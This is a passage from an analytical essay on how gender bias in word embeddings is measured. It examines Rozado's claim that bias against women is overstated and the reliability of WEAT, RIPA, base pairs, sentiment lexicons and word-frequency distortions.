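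Bolukbasi and colleagues also had crowd workers rate *janitor*, *mechanic*, *carpenter* and *laborer*, and their questionnaire gave *janitor* as an example of a stereotypically male word. Rozado's examples are therefore compatible with the claim that embeddings stereotype occupations by gender. But the extreme lists cannot support the narrower claim that embeddings associate prestigious occupations with men rather than women.

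### Whether an accurate lean is a bias

Rozado objects to calling a gender lean biased when it matches the labour market. He would use separate terms for models that capture real but uneven statistics and models that harm a protected group because they get the statistics wrong.

Other researchers accept the same correlation but draw different conclusions from it. Garg and colleagues take the workforce as the baseline and treat anything beyond it as additional bias in the language. Sutton and colleagues conclude that biases in embeddings reflect biases in the world, but still try to remove them. Kozlowski and colleagues write that embeddings contain harmful stereotypes only because they "accurately reflect cultural systems" full of them. They advise people who study culture to leave the stereotypes in place.

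Part of the disagreement is about what an embedding should accurately reflect. The joint regression suggests that leans follow stereotypes more closely than employment, which would make an embedding a good record of what people think and a less good record of who works where. Rozado's defence applies only to the part of a lean that matches the workforce. The rest is about half of the variation in the Google News embedding and much more in some others.

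A correlation also cannot show whether an embedding exaggerates the gender imbalance in jobs, because the correlation with employment would be the same if every lean were twice as large. Garg and colleagues say that the leans match the size of the imbalance in each job as well as its direction, but they found only that balanced jobs are close to neutral and that leans grow with the imbalance. This does not establish how large a lean should be for a job in which, say, 20% of workers are women.

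An accurate fact about a group can also be irrelevant to a decision about one person. Suppose an employer is choosing among applicants who all have engineering degrees and similar experience. The fact that most engineers are men does not help to identify the best applicant, because every applicant is already an engineer. A program that ranked the men higher for that reason would be making a mistake, even if the embedding accurately reflected the workforce. The same kind of information would be useful to a historian who uses old books to estimate which jobs women did in the 1950s.

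## Does an average of positive and negative words measure bias against a group?

Occupation words are a small part of any vocabulary, and Rozado's argument about women depends mostly on other words. The argument has five steps.

1. In most popular embeddings, positive words lean slightly female on average and negative words lean slightly male.
2. An embedding has a systemic bias against a group only if negative words, over a large and varied lexicon, lie closer to that group.
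3. So most popular embeddings have no systemic bias against women.
4. The concern in the research literature is that they do.
5. So the concern is overstated.

The measurement in step 1 holds up fairly well, except on first names. The argument depends most on step 2, which is a decision about what "systemic bias" means. It assumes associations can offset one another, so that a link between women and *graceful* can make up for a weak link between women and *engineer*.

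Rozado uses the word "bias" this way to stay consistent with earlier studies. In those studies, researchers found that names common among African Americans lay nearer to unpleasant words than names common among white Americans did, and called this a racial bias. But their conclusion required only that a negative average be enough to show bias. Rozado also needs the converse, that there is no systemic bias without a negative average. By that standard, an embedding that linked women with kindness, beauty and badly paid work could count as free of systemic bias.

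Step 4 is partly true. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) quotes a sentence in which Bolukbasi and colleagues complain that nobody had recognized "how blatantly sexist the embeddings are". This claim is about whole embeddings, so an average over thousands of words is a fair way to answer it, but not a narrower concern about jobs.

### Ten words and three answers

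The example below uses invented numbers to show how much the result depends on the choice of words. Positive numbers mean a word leans female, and negative numbers mean it leans male. *Nurse* counts as lower-status only in comparison with *engineer* and *architect*.

| Word | Label | Lean |
|---|---|---|
| engineer | higher-status job | −0.12 |
| architect | higher-status job | −0.10 |
| janitor | lower-status job | −0.08 |
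| nurse | lower-status job | +0.12 |
| receptionist | lower-status job | +0.14 |
| graceful | positive | +0.12 |
| cheerful | positive | +0.06 |
| murderer | negative | −0.10 |
| brutal | negative | −0.08 |
| victim | negative | +0.06 |

The higher-status jobs average −0.11 and the lower-status jobs +0.06, so the higher-status jobs are 0.17 further towards the male side. A researcher who had only these five jobs would report a bias against women, even though *janitor* leans male. The positive words average +0.09 and the negative words −0.04, which puts the positive words 0.13 further towards the female side. If the researcher had only these five words instead, they would report a bias against men.

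Now pool all ten, counting higher-status jobs as favourable and lower-status jobs as unfavourable. The favourable words average −0.01 and the unfavourable words +0.01, so the bias almost disappears. If *s* is the share of job words in the pooled list, and each kind of word keeps the same averages and the same mix of favourable and unfavourable words, the gap is

$$\text{gap}=0.13\,(1-s)-0.17\,s$$

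With 10% job words, the gap is +0.10 and the embedding seems to favour women, but with 70% the gap is −0.08 and it seems to favour men. The sign changes at about 43%, even though no word's lean has changed. A Pearson correlation between the leans and a two-valued label always has the same sign as this gap, so it would change sign at the same point.

Sentiment lexicons probably contain few job titles, because people compile them to detect the mood of a text and *engineer* is emotionally neutral.

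Some of Rozado's smaller lexicons each cover a single subject, so their results can be roughly compared with real gender differences in that subject. The table gives more of the average correlations from the 2019 version. Positive numbers again mean that favourable words lie further towards the female end.

| Lexicon | Words | Men to women | Masculine to feminine | Male to female names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
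| Nice and mean adjectives | 228 | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| Happy and sad adjectives | 122 | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Intelligent and dull adjectives | 38 | 0.27 | 0.27 | −0.05 |
| Vice and virtue | 1,277 | 0.14 | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| Hostility and affiliation | 1,176 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Gains and losses of enlightenment | 151 | 0.13 | −0.15 | −0.22 |

On the axis from men to women, words on every subject, including intelligence, lean the same way. This supports Rozado, because the favourable lean is not limited to words for niceness. On the other two axes, the direction depends on the subject. Words for being nice or happy lean female, while words for gaining enlightenment lean male, and an average over all the lexicons hides this difference.

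The enlightenment result is weak evidence by itself. With 151 words, a correlation of −0.22 is compatible with a true value from about −0.37 to −0.06. It is also the most extreme of the 17 results on first names, and Rozado criticizes the practice of picking out the most extreme result. None of the 17 lexicons is a list of jobs.

### Sufferers and wrongdoers

Rozado raises a different problem with the averages. Lexicons often label both *sufferer* and *uncompassionate* as negative, but *sufferer* describes someone to whom something bad has happened and can arouse sympathy, while *uncompassionate* describes a character flaw and can arouse hostility. If negative words are associated more with men because newspapers report so many male casualties and prisoners, that association doesn't show that writers think badly of men.

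In the invented example, *victim* leans female and counts against women just as *murderer* counts against men. The gap in favour of women is 0.13 with all three negative words, but it would be 0.18 with only the two words for wrongdoing and 0.03 with only *victim*.

To tell the two kinds of association apart, Rozado used pairs of opposites from WordNet, a database of English words and the relations between their meanings. The method has four steps.

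1. Take a pair of opposites, such as *unintelligent* and *intelligent*, and subtract one vector from the other. This gives an axis from the first word to the second.
2. Calculate the cosine between that axis and the axis for a group, such as the one from men to women.
3. Repeat this for all 3,872 pairs and rank them by how closely they line up with the group's axis.
4. Read the words at the top of the ranking to see whether they describe suffering or bad character.

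An axis from *paternal* to *maternal* should line up closely with the gender axis, while one from *centrifugal* to *centripetal* should be nearly at right angles to it. Many of the best-aligned pairs are neither good nor bad, so Rozado also made a shorter list by taking the 100 best-aligned pairs and keeping only the words that the Harvard lexicon labels positive or negative.

Rozado's main text reports that, for politics, this method places words such as *intolerant*, *stingy*, *uneducated* and *violent* on the conservative side, and words such as *generous*, *tolerant* and *humane* on the liberal side. Rozado concludes that the negative words associated with conservatives describe character, not suffering. The figures for gender are in an appendix, and the main text draws no conclusion from them. The paper's claim about women therefore relies on the overall average, without an argument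 about which kind of negative word leans male.

A list of antonyms is also likely to miss words that matter for gender, such as *murderer* and *victim*, because they have no obvious opposites. Such a list will tend to contain adjectives, and because many of these describe character, it could make any group's associations look more like judgements of character than they are. On a gender axis, pairs gendered by definition, like *paternal* and *maternal*, will also take up places near the top.

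The subject lexicons offer some indirect evidence that aggression is part of what leans male. On the axis from men to women, the correlation is 0.22 for hostility and affiliation and 0.28 for conflict and cooperation, both above the weighted average of 0.14 for all 17 lexicons. But these correlations could also come mostly from the friendly words leaning female. A direct test would have people sort the negative words into suffering and wrongdoing, then compare the average lean of each group.

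### Four definitions of bias

Whether an average can measure bias also depends on what "bias" means, and researchers have often left this unclear. Blodgett and colleagues surveyed 146 papers on bias in language software, 54 of them about embeddings. Of all 146, 16% gave only vague reasons for the work or none, and 32% gave no apparent ethical reason, often because they focused on how well the software performed. Even papers with a clear motive often did not explain which behaviour was harmful, how, to whom and why.

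Researchers have used "racial bias" for three different things: names that lie near unpleasant words in a word embedding, software that scores the emotion in a sentence differently when the name in it changes, and filters that rate tweets in African-American English as more offensive. The first two concern how text portrays people, while the third concerns how software treats the people who write it.

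At least four definitions of bias appear in the dispute about gender. The last two correspond to what Blodgett and colleagues call representational and allocational harm. Representational harm occurs when a system portrays a group less favourably, demeans it or ignores it. Allocational harm occurs when a system distributes jobs, credit or other goods unfairly. Whether the ten invented words show bias depends on the definition.

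| Definition of bias | Verdict on the ten words |
|---|---|
| Any departure from equality | All ten are biased, some against women and some against men |
| Departure from the facts | *Engineer*, *janitor*, *nurse* and *murderer* lean in the right direction; *graceful* has no fact to match |
| Harmful portrayal | Men can object to *murderer* and *brutal*, women to *victim* and to the split between *engineer* and *receptionist* |
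| Unfair allocation | No verdict until a program uses the embedding to make a decision |

If bias is any departure from equality, Rozado's results show that researchers have reported only part of the bias. They don't show that the reported part is exaggerated, because finding that *murderer* leans male doesn't reduce the male lean of *engineer*.

If bias means a departure from the facts, most words in a sentiment lexicon can't be checked for it. Official statistics give the share of engineers who are women, but no statistics show how gracefulness is divided between men and women. Even *victim* is difficult, since most murder victims are men and most rape victims are women. Whether a gender association that matches the workforce should count as bias is a separate dispute.

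The average is most useful when bias is defined as harmful portrayal. An average over thousands of words is a reasonable first measure of whether text portrays women less favourably than men on balance, and it comes out slightly in women's favour. Rozado's conclusion therefore follows if bias is judged on balance, but not if each stereotype does its own harm, because positive words then cannot offset negative ones. Under the theory of benevolent sexism, the positive words may also contribute to the harm.

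Rozado wants to replace "bias" with separate terms that distinguish accurate statistics from inaccurate ones, and models that treat individuals alike from models that enforce equal outcomes between groups. The 2019 version adds a distinction between outputs that take a group's base rate into account and outputs that ignore it. He describes these categories but does not suggest names for them.

Blodgett and colleagues agree with Rozado that the word "bias" is too vague. Rozado proposes categories that are mostly statistical, so two people could agree on how to classify a model but disagree about whether anything is wrong with it. Blodgett and colleagues hold that calling something bias is always a value judgement, and they want researchers to state that judgement openly.

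Rozado's proposed categories have no obvious place for the association of *graceful* with women, which is neither an accurate nor an inaccurate statistic. The other proposal would not stop a researcher from looking only for harm to women, though it would make that choice easier for readers to see.

### Why average at all?

Averaging over a large lexicon makes it harder for researchers to pick the words that suit them. If the words' gender leans follow bell curves and the correlation is 0.14, about 4,200 of the 9,181 negative words in Rozado's combined lexicons fall in the more female half of the list and about 5,000 in the more male half. With so many on each side, anyone could quickly find twenty genuine and shocking examples to support a claim that an embedding is hostile to women, or to men.

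A ready-made lexicon removes most of a researcher's freedom to pick words that produce a particular result. The Harvard General Inquirer goes back to the 1960s, long before anyone studied gender in word embeddings, so nobody could have chosen its words to influence those studies. A critic who rejects the average needs another way to prevent cherry-picking.

However, using a lexicon still means choosing how much each word counts. Rozado's correlations give every word equal weight, whether writers use it every day or once in a million words. If a lexicon has thirty words for cruelty and three for competence, cruelty counts ten times as much. The number of words on each topic therefore acts as a judgement about what matters to women or men, although the people who compiled the lexicon did not intend one.

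Researchers can also prevent cherry-picking by fixing a separate word list for each subject before they see the results, as Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan did. Chaloner and Maldonado (2019), in *Measuring Gender Bias in Word Embeddings across Domains*, used WEAT to test separate categories, including career versus family, intelligence versus appearance, and strength versus weakness. Testing categories separately keeps a good result on manners from offsetting a bad one on careers. But someone still has to choose the categories, and a list without crime or violence would miss the associations Rozado noticed.

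### The words a program uses

The best reply to the average is that a hiring program does not use the whole lexicon. Suppose a program represents a job advertisement and a résumé as vectors of length one, *a* and *r*, and ranks applicants by the dot product. With *g* as the gender axis, the score splits into two parts:

$$a\cdot r=(a\cdot g)(r\cdot g)+a_{\perp}\cdot r_{\perp}$$

The first term is the advertisement's lean multiplied by the résumé's lean. The last term is what remains after removing the gender direction from both vectors.

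If an advertisement for an engineer has a lean of −0.12, and two résumés are identical except that a man's name gives one a lean of −0.20 and a woman's name gives the other a lean of +0.20, gender adds 0.024 to the man's score and subtracts 0.024 from the woman's. The calculation doesn't include the leans of *graceful* and *murderer*, so they can't offset this difference. An embedding could therefore rank the woman's résumé below the man's even if it favoured women on every sentiment lexicon.

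The same formula also disadvantages men. For a nursing job with a lean of +0.12, the woman gains 0.024 and the man loses 0.024. Whether women lose overall depends on which jobs use the program and how well they pay, so a list of leans is not enough to determine it.

The reply also needs evidence from working systems. Blodgett and colleagues found that 30 of the 146 papers they reviewed gave unfair allocation as a reason for the research, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. They note that papers on embeddings were especially likely to cite imagined effects on tasks such as filtering résumés as motivation. They also argue that demeaning portrayals are harmful in themselves, so researchers should not need a hypothetical effect on hiring to show that they matter.

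For some programs, the sentiment average is closer to the right measure. Rozado mentions systems that profile people on social media, and the 2019 version also mentions systems that monitor what they write. Sweeney and Najafian, of MIT, object that measures like WEAT do not explain how an embedding could cause discrimination in use. They instead compare how much negative sentiment an embedding attaches to different groups. If a program flags hostile comments using an embedding whose negative words lean male, it could be slightly more likely to flag a harmless remark about men, and the lean of *engineer* would hardly matter.

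## How much the results depend on the method of measurement

Bolukbasi and colleagues, Caliskan and colleagues, and Rozado disagree about what gender leans mean, but they all calculate them in much the same way. Researchers who tested these calculations found that a single word's lean is often unreliable. It can change with the base pair, the form of the word, and how common the words are in the text. Results for large groups of words are steadier, but some errors push a whole group in the same direction, so they do not average out.

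### Ten base pairs, ten answers

Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020), in *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, measured whether 320 occupations lean male or female in the Google News embedding. They did this ten times, each time with a different base pair from the 2016 paper, such as *she* and *he*. Only about a quarter of the occupations leaned the same way with all ten pairs. By one of the measures they tested, *surgeon* leans male with *she* and *he* but female with *woman* and *man*.

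They measured agreement between base pairs with kappa, which is 0 when the pairs agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. For the usual projection, kappa was 0.45. If male and female leans are about equally common, two base pairs give opposite directions for roughly 27 occupations in 100.

The results also depend on the form of the word. With *she* and *he* as the base pair, *surgeon* leans male and *surgeons* leans female, though people's stereotype of a surgeon doesn't depend on whether the word is singular or plural. The average agreement (kappa) between singular and plural forms was 0.46 across 230 occupations. It was only 0.29 between ordinary words and the same words in capital letters.

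Zhang and colleagues also tested words with a known answer. These were 26 animal words, half male and half female, such as *rooster* and *hen*, and 58 words for traits that a 1970s psychological inventory classed as desirable in men or in women, such as *assertive* and *compassionate*. The table converts some of their kappas into scores. Someone guessing would get 13 animals and about half of the traits right.

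| Base pair | Animals correct, out of 26 | Traits correct, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| she, he | 20 | 68% |
| woman, man | 20 | 54% |
| mother, father | 16 | 73% |
| gal, guy | 19 | 70% |
| female, male | 14 | 51% |

A wrong answer on traits could mean that the stereotype has faded since the 1970s, and *lion* can mean an animal of either sex. Even so, the pair *female* and *male* is close to useless on both lists, and no pair is best on both.

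The angles between the axes explain much of this disagreement. The axes from the ten base pairs have an average cosine of 0.5 with one another, which corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. For a word that points in a random direction, the chance that two axes put it on opposite sides is the angle between them divided by 180 degrees. At 60 degrees, that chance is one in three, which is close to the 27% for occupations.

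The same reasoning shows why it helps to combine several pairs. If all pairs have a cosine of ρ with one another, two axes that each average *n* different pairs have a cosine of

$$\frac{n\rho}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

With ρ at 0.5 and ten pairs in each axis, this is 0.91, and the two axes would disagree on only one random word in seven. Bolukbasi and colleagues combined ten pairs for their gender direction, but used only *she* and *he* for their lists of extreme occupations. Occupations near the middle of that ranking are more likely to change sides with a different pair than those at the ends, such as *nurse* and *captain*.

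### Similar words and the 2016 analogies

Zhang and colleagues object to the analogies for a reason other than the software's refusal to return input words. To answer "*man* is to *computer programmer* as *woman* is to what?", the solver subtracts *man* from *computer programmer* and adds *woman*. But the vectors for *man* and *woman* are similar, with a cosine of 0.77 compared with an average of 0.13 for random pairs of words. The result is therefore close to *computer programmer*, and the answer will be some word similar to it. *Homemaker* is one such word, and its cosine with *computer programmer* is 0.50.

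To show that the solver's answers need not involve gender, the researchers put words from 550 pairs unrelated to gender, such as *apple* and *apples*, into "*man* is to *x* as *woman* is to what?" The solver returned the other word in the pair 22% of the time, and 76% of the time when that word was a plural.

They conclude that *homemaker* appears because of its similarity to *computer programmer*, not because of bias, which goes a little too far. The cosine similarity between the two terms is 0.50, which is high for two random words but lower than the average of 0.62 within the 550 pairs, so *computer programmer* probably has closer neighbours. Similarity alone would have produced one of those neighbours, and *homemaker* can rank above them only because it lies further in the female direction.

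The analogies that Bolukbasi and colleagues generated from *she* and *he* have the same weakness, because their distance limit only allows word pairs with a cosine similarity of at least 0.5.

### How WEAT can exaggerate

Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, identify two flaws in the Word Embedding Association Test. The first is in the effect size, which divides the difference between two groups' average scores by the standard deviation of all the words' scores. When each group contains a single word, the standard deviation is half the difference, so the effect size is always 2 or −2, the largest possible. The second flaw is that the result can depend on which words define gender. They found that *door* was more male than *curtain* when *masculine* and *feminine* defined gender, but more female than *curtain* when *man* and *woman*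 did. Both results had the maximum effect size and a p-value of 0.

The p-value is uninformative here because there are only two ways to sort two words into two groups of one word each. The 2017 gender tests had eight words on each side, which makes such absurd results much less likely.

The other flaw is that a cosine divides by the length of each word's vector, which depends on how often the word occurs. Suppose a neutral word has a vector of length 2 and a dot product of 4 with both *she* and *he*. If the vector for *she* has length 4 and the vector for *he* has length 5, the cosines are 0.5 and 0.4, and the neutral word appears to lean female. Ethayarajh and colleagues think this often goes unnoticed because most gendered words have a counterpart that is about equally common. Pronouns are an exception, since *he* occurs 11.8 million times in the English Wikipedia of 2021 and *she* 3.5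 million times.

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation*, argue that WEAT also hides uncertainty, because it averages each word's cosines before testing for significance. They simulated tests on unbiased random cosines and report that 38% gave a result at least as extreme as an effect size of 1.27. This figure does not fit the set-up they describe, because with eight independent words on each side, chance effect sizes have a standard deviation of about 0.5, and fewer than one test in 100 should reach 1.27 in either direction. The 2017 result for careers and family, with effect sizes above 1.8, is very unlikely to be noise of this kind.

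Their argument for using comparison words is stronger. The cosine similarity between *woman* and a stereotyped word is hard to judge without knowing how close *woman* is to ordinary words about people. When they added such words and neutral words, the differences were usually small, and the short word lists common in this research seldom gave strong grounds for claiming a systematic bias.

*GloVe* vectors are estimated from a limited amount of text, which adds further uncertainty. *Statistical Uncertainty in Word Embeddings* (2024) introduces a way to calculate margins of error for these vectors. In its example of three gender associations, the margins are too wide to show which is strongest.

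### Does word2vec exaggerate the text?

Ethayarajh and colleagues propose a replacement for WEAT, the relational inner product association (RIPA). For a base pair *x* and *y*, it is

$$\text{RIPA}(w)=\frac{w\cdot(x-y)}{\lVert x-y\rVert}$$

This is the usual projection onto a gender axis, except that the vectors keep their original lengths. For an ideal word2vec embedding, it is proportional to the logarithm of how much more likely *w* is to occur near *x* than near *y*. This is useful because a researcher can also calculate that quantity directly from the text and check whether the embedding has changed it.

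They did this for word2vec vectors trained on Wikipedia. In the table, positive numbers mean a female lean. The averages ignore direction.

| Word or group | Lean in the text | Lean in the embedding |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | +0.190 | +1.047 |
| housekeeper | +0.132 | +0.927 |
| doctor | +0.135 | +0.059 |
| architect | +0.063 | −0.162 |
| Average of 68 stereotyped words | 0.253 | 0.450 |
| Average of 164 words gendered by definition | 0.231 | 0.522 |
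| Average of 200 neutral words | 0.125 | 0.119 |

Word2vec leaves neutral words about as gendered as they were in the text, but makes the average stereotyped word nearly 80% more gendered. *Nurse* is more than five times as gendered in the embedding as in the text. *Architect* switches from one gender to the other, and *doctor* moves closer to neutral. The researchers attribute the amplification to indirect similarity, in which *nurse* moves towards *woman* partly because the two words share neighbours.

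This result is the best support so far for the claim by Bolukbasi and colleagues that embeddings amplify bias, though it concerns the step from text to embedding, not decisions about people. The way the words were selected may explain part of the result. The 68 words come from the 2016 analogies, which a program found by searching another word2vec embedding for strong gender differences. Words with strong gender differences in one embedding will probably have them in a similar one, regardless of their gender lean in the text.

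RIPA's results still depend on the choice of base pair. When Zhang and colleagues replaced *man* and *woman* with *king* and *queen*, the measured bias changed direction for 91 of the 320 occupations. RIPA's inventors had expected this replacement to make a negligible difference.

### Frequent words and male words

An embedding also reflects how common each word is, and this effect can be mistaken for a gender association. Valentini and colleagues sorted the vocabularies of two pretrained embeddings by frequency and used eight female and eight male words to measure the average gender lean at each frequency level. In a GloVe model, roughly the 3,000 most frequent words leaned strongly male on average, and rarer words leaned female. In the Google News word2vec model, only the 100 most frequent words showed a large male shift.

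The method can produce a gender lean from word frequency alone. To test whether common words lean male because they appear more often in male contexts, the researchers trained new embeddings on Wikipedia with all its words in random order. Shuffling preserves each word's frequency but destroys its context, so no word can have a real association with women or men. On average across five shuffled copies, frequent words still leaned male in both GloVe and word2vec, with large effect sizes for words that occur more than about 10,000 times. Rare words leaned female in GloVe and slightly male in word2vec.

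Their explanation is that male words such as *he* and *his* are much more common than female ones, and embeddings tend to place common words near other common words. They recommend an alternative that needs no embedding and simply counts which words occur near each other:

$$\text{lean}(w)=\log\frac{P(w\mid\text{female words})}{P(w\mid\text{male words})}$$

The top of the fraction is *w*'s share of the words near female words, and the bottom is its share of the words near male words. If *nurse* makes up 30 of every 100,000 words near female words and 10 of every 100,000 near male ones, its lean is log 3, or about 1.1. In the shuffled text, this measure gave a slight male lean at every frequency but showed no clear trend with frequency. RIPA approximates this measure in an ideal word2vec embedding.

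Counting is also unreliable for rare words, where the counts are noisy, and it misses indirect links between words that share neighbours. Phrases like *male nurse* can skew the counts too.

In *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022) deleted random Wikipedia sentences containing *he* until the word occurred a million, 100,000 or 10,000 times, while *she* stayed above three million. They measured the leans of 4,384 words with *she* and *he* as the base pair. Random deletion should not change the kinds of words that appear near *he*, so the leans should have stayed about the same.

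FastText, word2vec and GloVe each went wrong in a different way. As *he* became rarer, fastText moved words of every frequency towards *she*, while word2vec moved only the frequent ones. GloVe moved frequent words towards *she* and rare words towards *he*, enough to reverse some rankings. *War* and *battle* could come out as more female than *hostess*, and *lioness* as more male than *wrestler*.

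Such reversals require an extreme imbalance. At the lowest setting, *she* was more than 300 times as common as *he*, whereas in the original text *he* is about three times as common as *she*. The experiment shows that the distortion exists and in which direction, but an ordinary text would distort the ranking less. The researchers suggest choosing female and male words with similar average frequencies, or duplicating documents until the two groups of words are balanced.

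### What the distortion does to each position

Caliskan and colleagues found that 77% of the 1,000 most frequent GloVe words lean male, but they measured this under the conditions in which the distortion is strongest. They tested very common words in GloVe, and their male word list includes *he*, *him* and *his*. In Wikipedia, the words on that list are about three times as common, by geometric mean, as their female counterparts. Some of the 77% may reflect a real preference for writing about men, but the figure can't show how much.

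The distortion might also affect their results for pleasantness and power. Pleasant words lean female less strongly in GloVe than in fastText (0.07 against 0.14), and powerful words lean male more strongly (−0.20 against −0.07). If pleasant and powerful words are both more common than their opposites, and GloVe makes common words lean male, that would produce both differences. The differences could also arise because the two embeddings were trained on different texts, but the possible distortion is still a reason to trust the larger GloVe figure for power less.

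Rozado's result appears to hold up better, but this is an inference, because no study has tested how word frequency affects it. People use positive words more often than negative ones, and this difference can distort measurements of bias. In *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022) trained word2vec on tweets from 214 American metropolitan areas and measured how close names common among Black Americans were to unpleasant words. The results correlated at 0.23 with local scores on a test of implicit racial bias. Once they controlled for how common the names were in local tweets, the correlation fell to 0.06 and was no longer significant. The embeddings had placed rare names near negative words because both were rare.

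In GloVe, the distortion should therefore move common positive words towards men and rarer negative words towards women. Rozado found the opposite pattern on the axis from men to women, so frequency cannot easily explain it and may even have hidden part of it. In the Google News model, the male shift affects mainly the top 100 words, which are mostly grammatical words that no sentiment lexicon would include. The link that van Loon and colleagues found between rarity and negativity would also tend to produce the opposite of Rozado's pattern there, because it makes the sex with the more common words look more positive. In fastText, the shift affects words of every frequency, and if it is about equal for all of them, it leaves their ranking unchanged.

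The effect on Rozado's main axis is probably small. Rozado describes the axis as built from words like *man*, *male*, *woman* and *female*, and doesn't mention pronouns. In Wikipedia, *man* is more common than *woman*, but *female* is more common than *male*, so the two sides nearly balance.

Word frequency is also a poor explanation for the broad pattern in occupations. *Nurse* leans strongly female although it is a fairly common word. Frequency could produce the correlation between a job title's lean and the share of women in that job only if the titles of jobs done mostly by men were systematically more common than those of jobs done mostly by women.

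### Word lists copied from earlier papers

Each of these measures starts from a list of words that someone chose. In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) collected 178 such lists from 18 highly cited papers on bias and found that seven of the papers had taken lists from earlier bias research. Reusing a list makes results comparable, but it also spreads any mistakes in the list. A list that suits news articles also may not suit novels or tweets.

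Some word lists already contain the association they are meant to test. A list for domestic work included *mom* and *mum*, which guarantees a link with women. One list of words for women consisted of terms like *nanny*, *librarians* and *socialite*. If a researcher used it to test whether an embedding associates women with stereotypically female jobs, the list for women and the list of jobs would both reflect the same stereotype.

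To test how much the choice of word list matters, Antoniak and Mimno trained embeddings on reader reviews of romance novels and of history and biography books. They then measured how close six published lists of female words lay to unpleasant words. The results were similar across lists for the romance reviews but varied widely for the history and biography reviews, so the choice of list could change which genre appeared to portray women more negatively.

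Results can even depend on how the gendered words are paired. When Antoniak and Mimno shuffled the pairs of female and male words used by Bolukbasi and colleagues, the differences between the paired words no longer shared one dominant direction. Rozado's method avoids this problem because it averages all the words on each side before subtracting, so the pairing doesn't affect the axis.

### Newer attempts at measurement

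Work from 2025 and 2026 has not produced a standard measure. *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026) reports the objection that one gender axis is not enough, because an embedding holds gender information in hundreds of directions. A word can show no gender lean on the main axis and still have stereotyped neighbours. Zhang and colleagues tested a measure that counts such neighbours, but its results depended on the choice of base pair even more than the projection's did, with a kappa of 0.29. According to *Assessing the quality and coherence of word embeddings* (2026), researchers also have no agreed measure for intersectional bias in static embeddings, such as bias that affects Black women differently from white women or Black men.

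Even so, researchers still use the old methods. *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* (2026) applies WEAT's cosine comparisons to embeddings of whole passages in software that recommends people for jobs.

Results for newer language models also depend on the method of measurement. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) varied the prompts used to test which pronouns a model prefers. When a prompt made it obvious that the test was about gender bias, the models more often chose gender-neutral, and sometimes female, pronouns instead of male ones. Counting the pronouns they chose also exaggerated small changes, compared with measuring the probability of each pronoun.

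### What agreement between embeddings can show

Against these doubts, Rozado can point out that the results changed little when a quarter of the words behind each axis were removed, and that the results from the seven embeddings have an average correlation of 0.77. But this figure covers all the axes, including those for wealth, age and religion. It could be high because the embeddings all place positive words nearer to the rich than to the poor, even if their results for gender differ.

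Averaging over thousands of words mostly cancels errors in individual words, such as *surgeon* leaning one way and *surgeons* the other. It does not cancel an error in the axis, because every word is measured against the same axis. Rozado's average correlations for the five gender axes range from 0.04 to 0.21, so the choice of gendered words used to define the axis matters even with 3,623 words in the lexicon.

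Finding the same result in several embeddings shows that it is not an accident of one text or one training run, but cannot rule out an error that the embeddings share. For example, if *he* is more common than *she* in every text, every GloVe model will shift common words towards *he*, so all the models will have the same error.

Agreement between models can test whether a result depends on a feature, such as vector length, only if the models differ in that feature. In *Effect of dimensionality change on the bias of word embeddings*, Rai (2023) trained word2vec and fastText on Wikipedia with vectors of different lengths and found that the measured bias varied significantly, with no consistent pattern. Six of Rozado's seven embeddings use vectors of 300 numbers per word. The seventh, the Twitter model, uses 200, and it is the one in which Rozado found no apparent overall gender bias.

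Comparing the results with data from outside the embedding gives better evidence. The gender leanings of occupation words pass this test because they correlate with employment statistics and with what people say about stereotypes. There are no comparable statistics for Rozado's sentiment result. The closest substitute would be to count how often each word in the lexicon occurs near female and male words in the original texts, and see whether the positive words still lean female.

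## Do women come out as more positive across names, languages and periods?

Rozado's claim that bias against women is overstated would be stronger if positive words were more closely associated with women in many kinds of text, not only in a handful of English embeddings. Other researchers have run similar tests on first names, 45 languages and two centuries of books. Some found the same tendency, others found no difference, and several found that positive words were more closely associated with men.

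### First names

Rozado's axis from 200 male to 200 female first names gave an average correlation of only 0.04. In an earlier test of names, Sutton and colleagues averaged the vectors of positive emotion words, and separately those of negative emotion words, from Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count, a set of word lists that psychologists use to analyze text. They then measured how close each name lay to the two averages.

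They started with the names from the WEAT career test, such as *John* and *Amy*. Names of both sexes lay closer to the positive words than to the negative ones, and the male names were slightly more positive. With a much longer list of baby names, they found no clear difference between the sexes, though later in the paper they describe the male names as slightly more positive on this list too.

This agrees closely with Rozado's figures. Sutton and colleagues appear to have used the same GloVe model, trained on Wikipedia and newswire, that Rozado did. Rozado found that positive words in that model lean towards *woman* but slightly towards male first names.

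Among the WEAT names, male names were clearly closer to words for work and female names to words for family, but the difference was minor on the longer list. Short lists of names can therefore exaggerate evidence of bias against women as well as differences in sentiment.

### Why names and nouns might differ

Sutton and colleagues also removed the direction between *himself* and *herself* from every vector. This closed 27% of the sentiment gap between male and female names for the WEAT names and 40% for the longer list. It should have closed nearly the whole gap if the names differed in sentiment only along that direction, so most of the gap has little to do with the difference between the pronouns.

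Part of the reason may be that names and the noun *woman* appear in text about different subjects. A name usually refers to a particular person, so its neighbours depend on why someone wrote about that person. In a news archive, they may be words about elections, football scores or court cases. *Woman* appears more often in descriptions and in general statements about women.

A text's subject matter can also make female names look more positive. *The Cinderella Complex* (2018) studied the language around the leading characters in 6,087 film synopses and found a higher overall level of happiness for female characters than for male ones. In newer language models, names and nouns can also score differently. *Profiling Bias in LLMs* (2024) put 200 first names and 18 words such as *mother* and *uncle* into neutral sentences like "This is Mary". It standardized the scores for names and words separately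 because early tests suggested that their averages could differ.

The words' other meanings probably matter less. *Grace*, *Joy* and *Hope* are pleasant words as well as names. Flattering names like these mostly belong to women, so they should make female names look more positive. *Man* can also mean humanity, and *men* is a common word for soldiers, which could place the male nouns closer to words about war.

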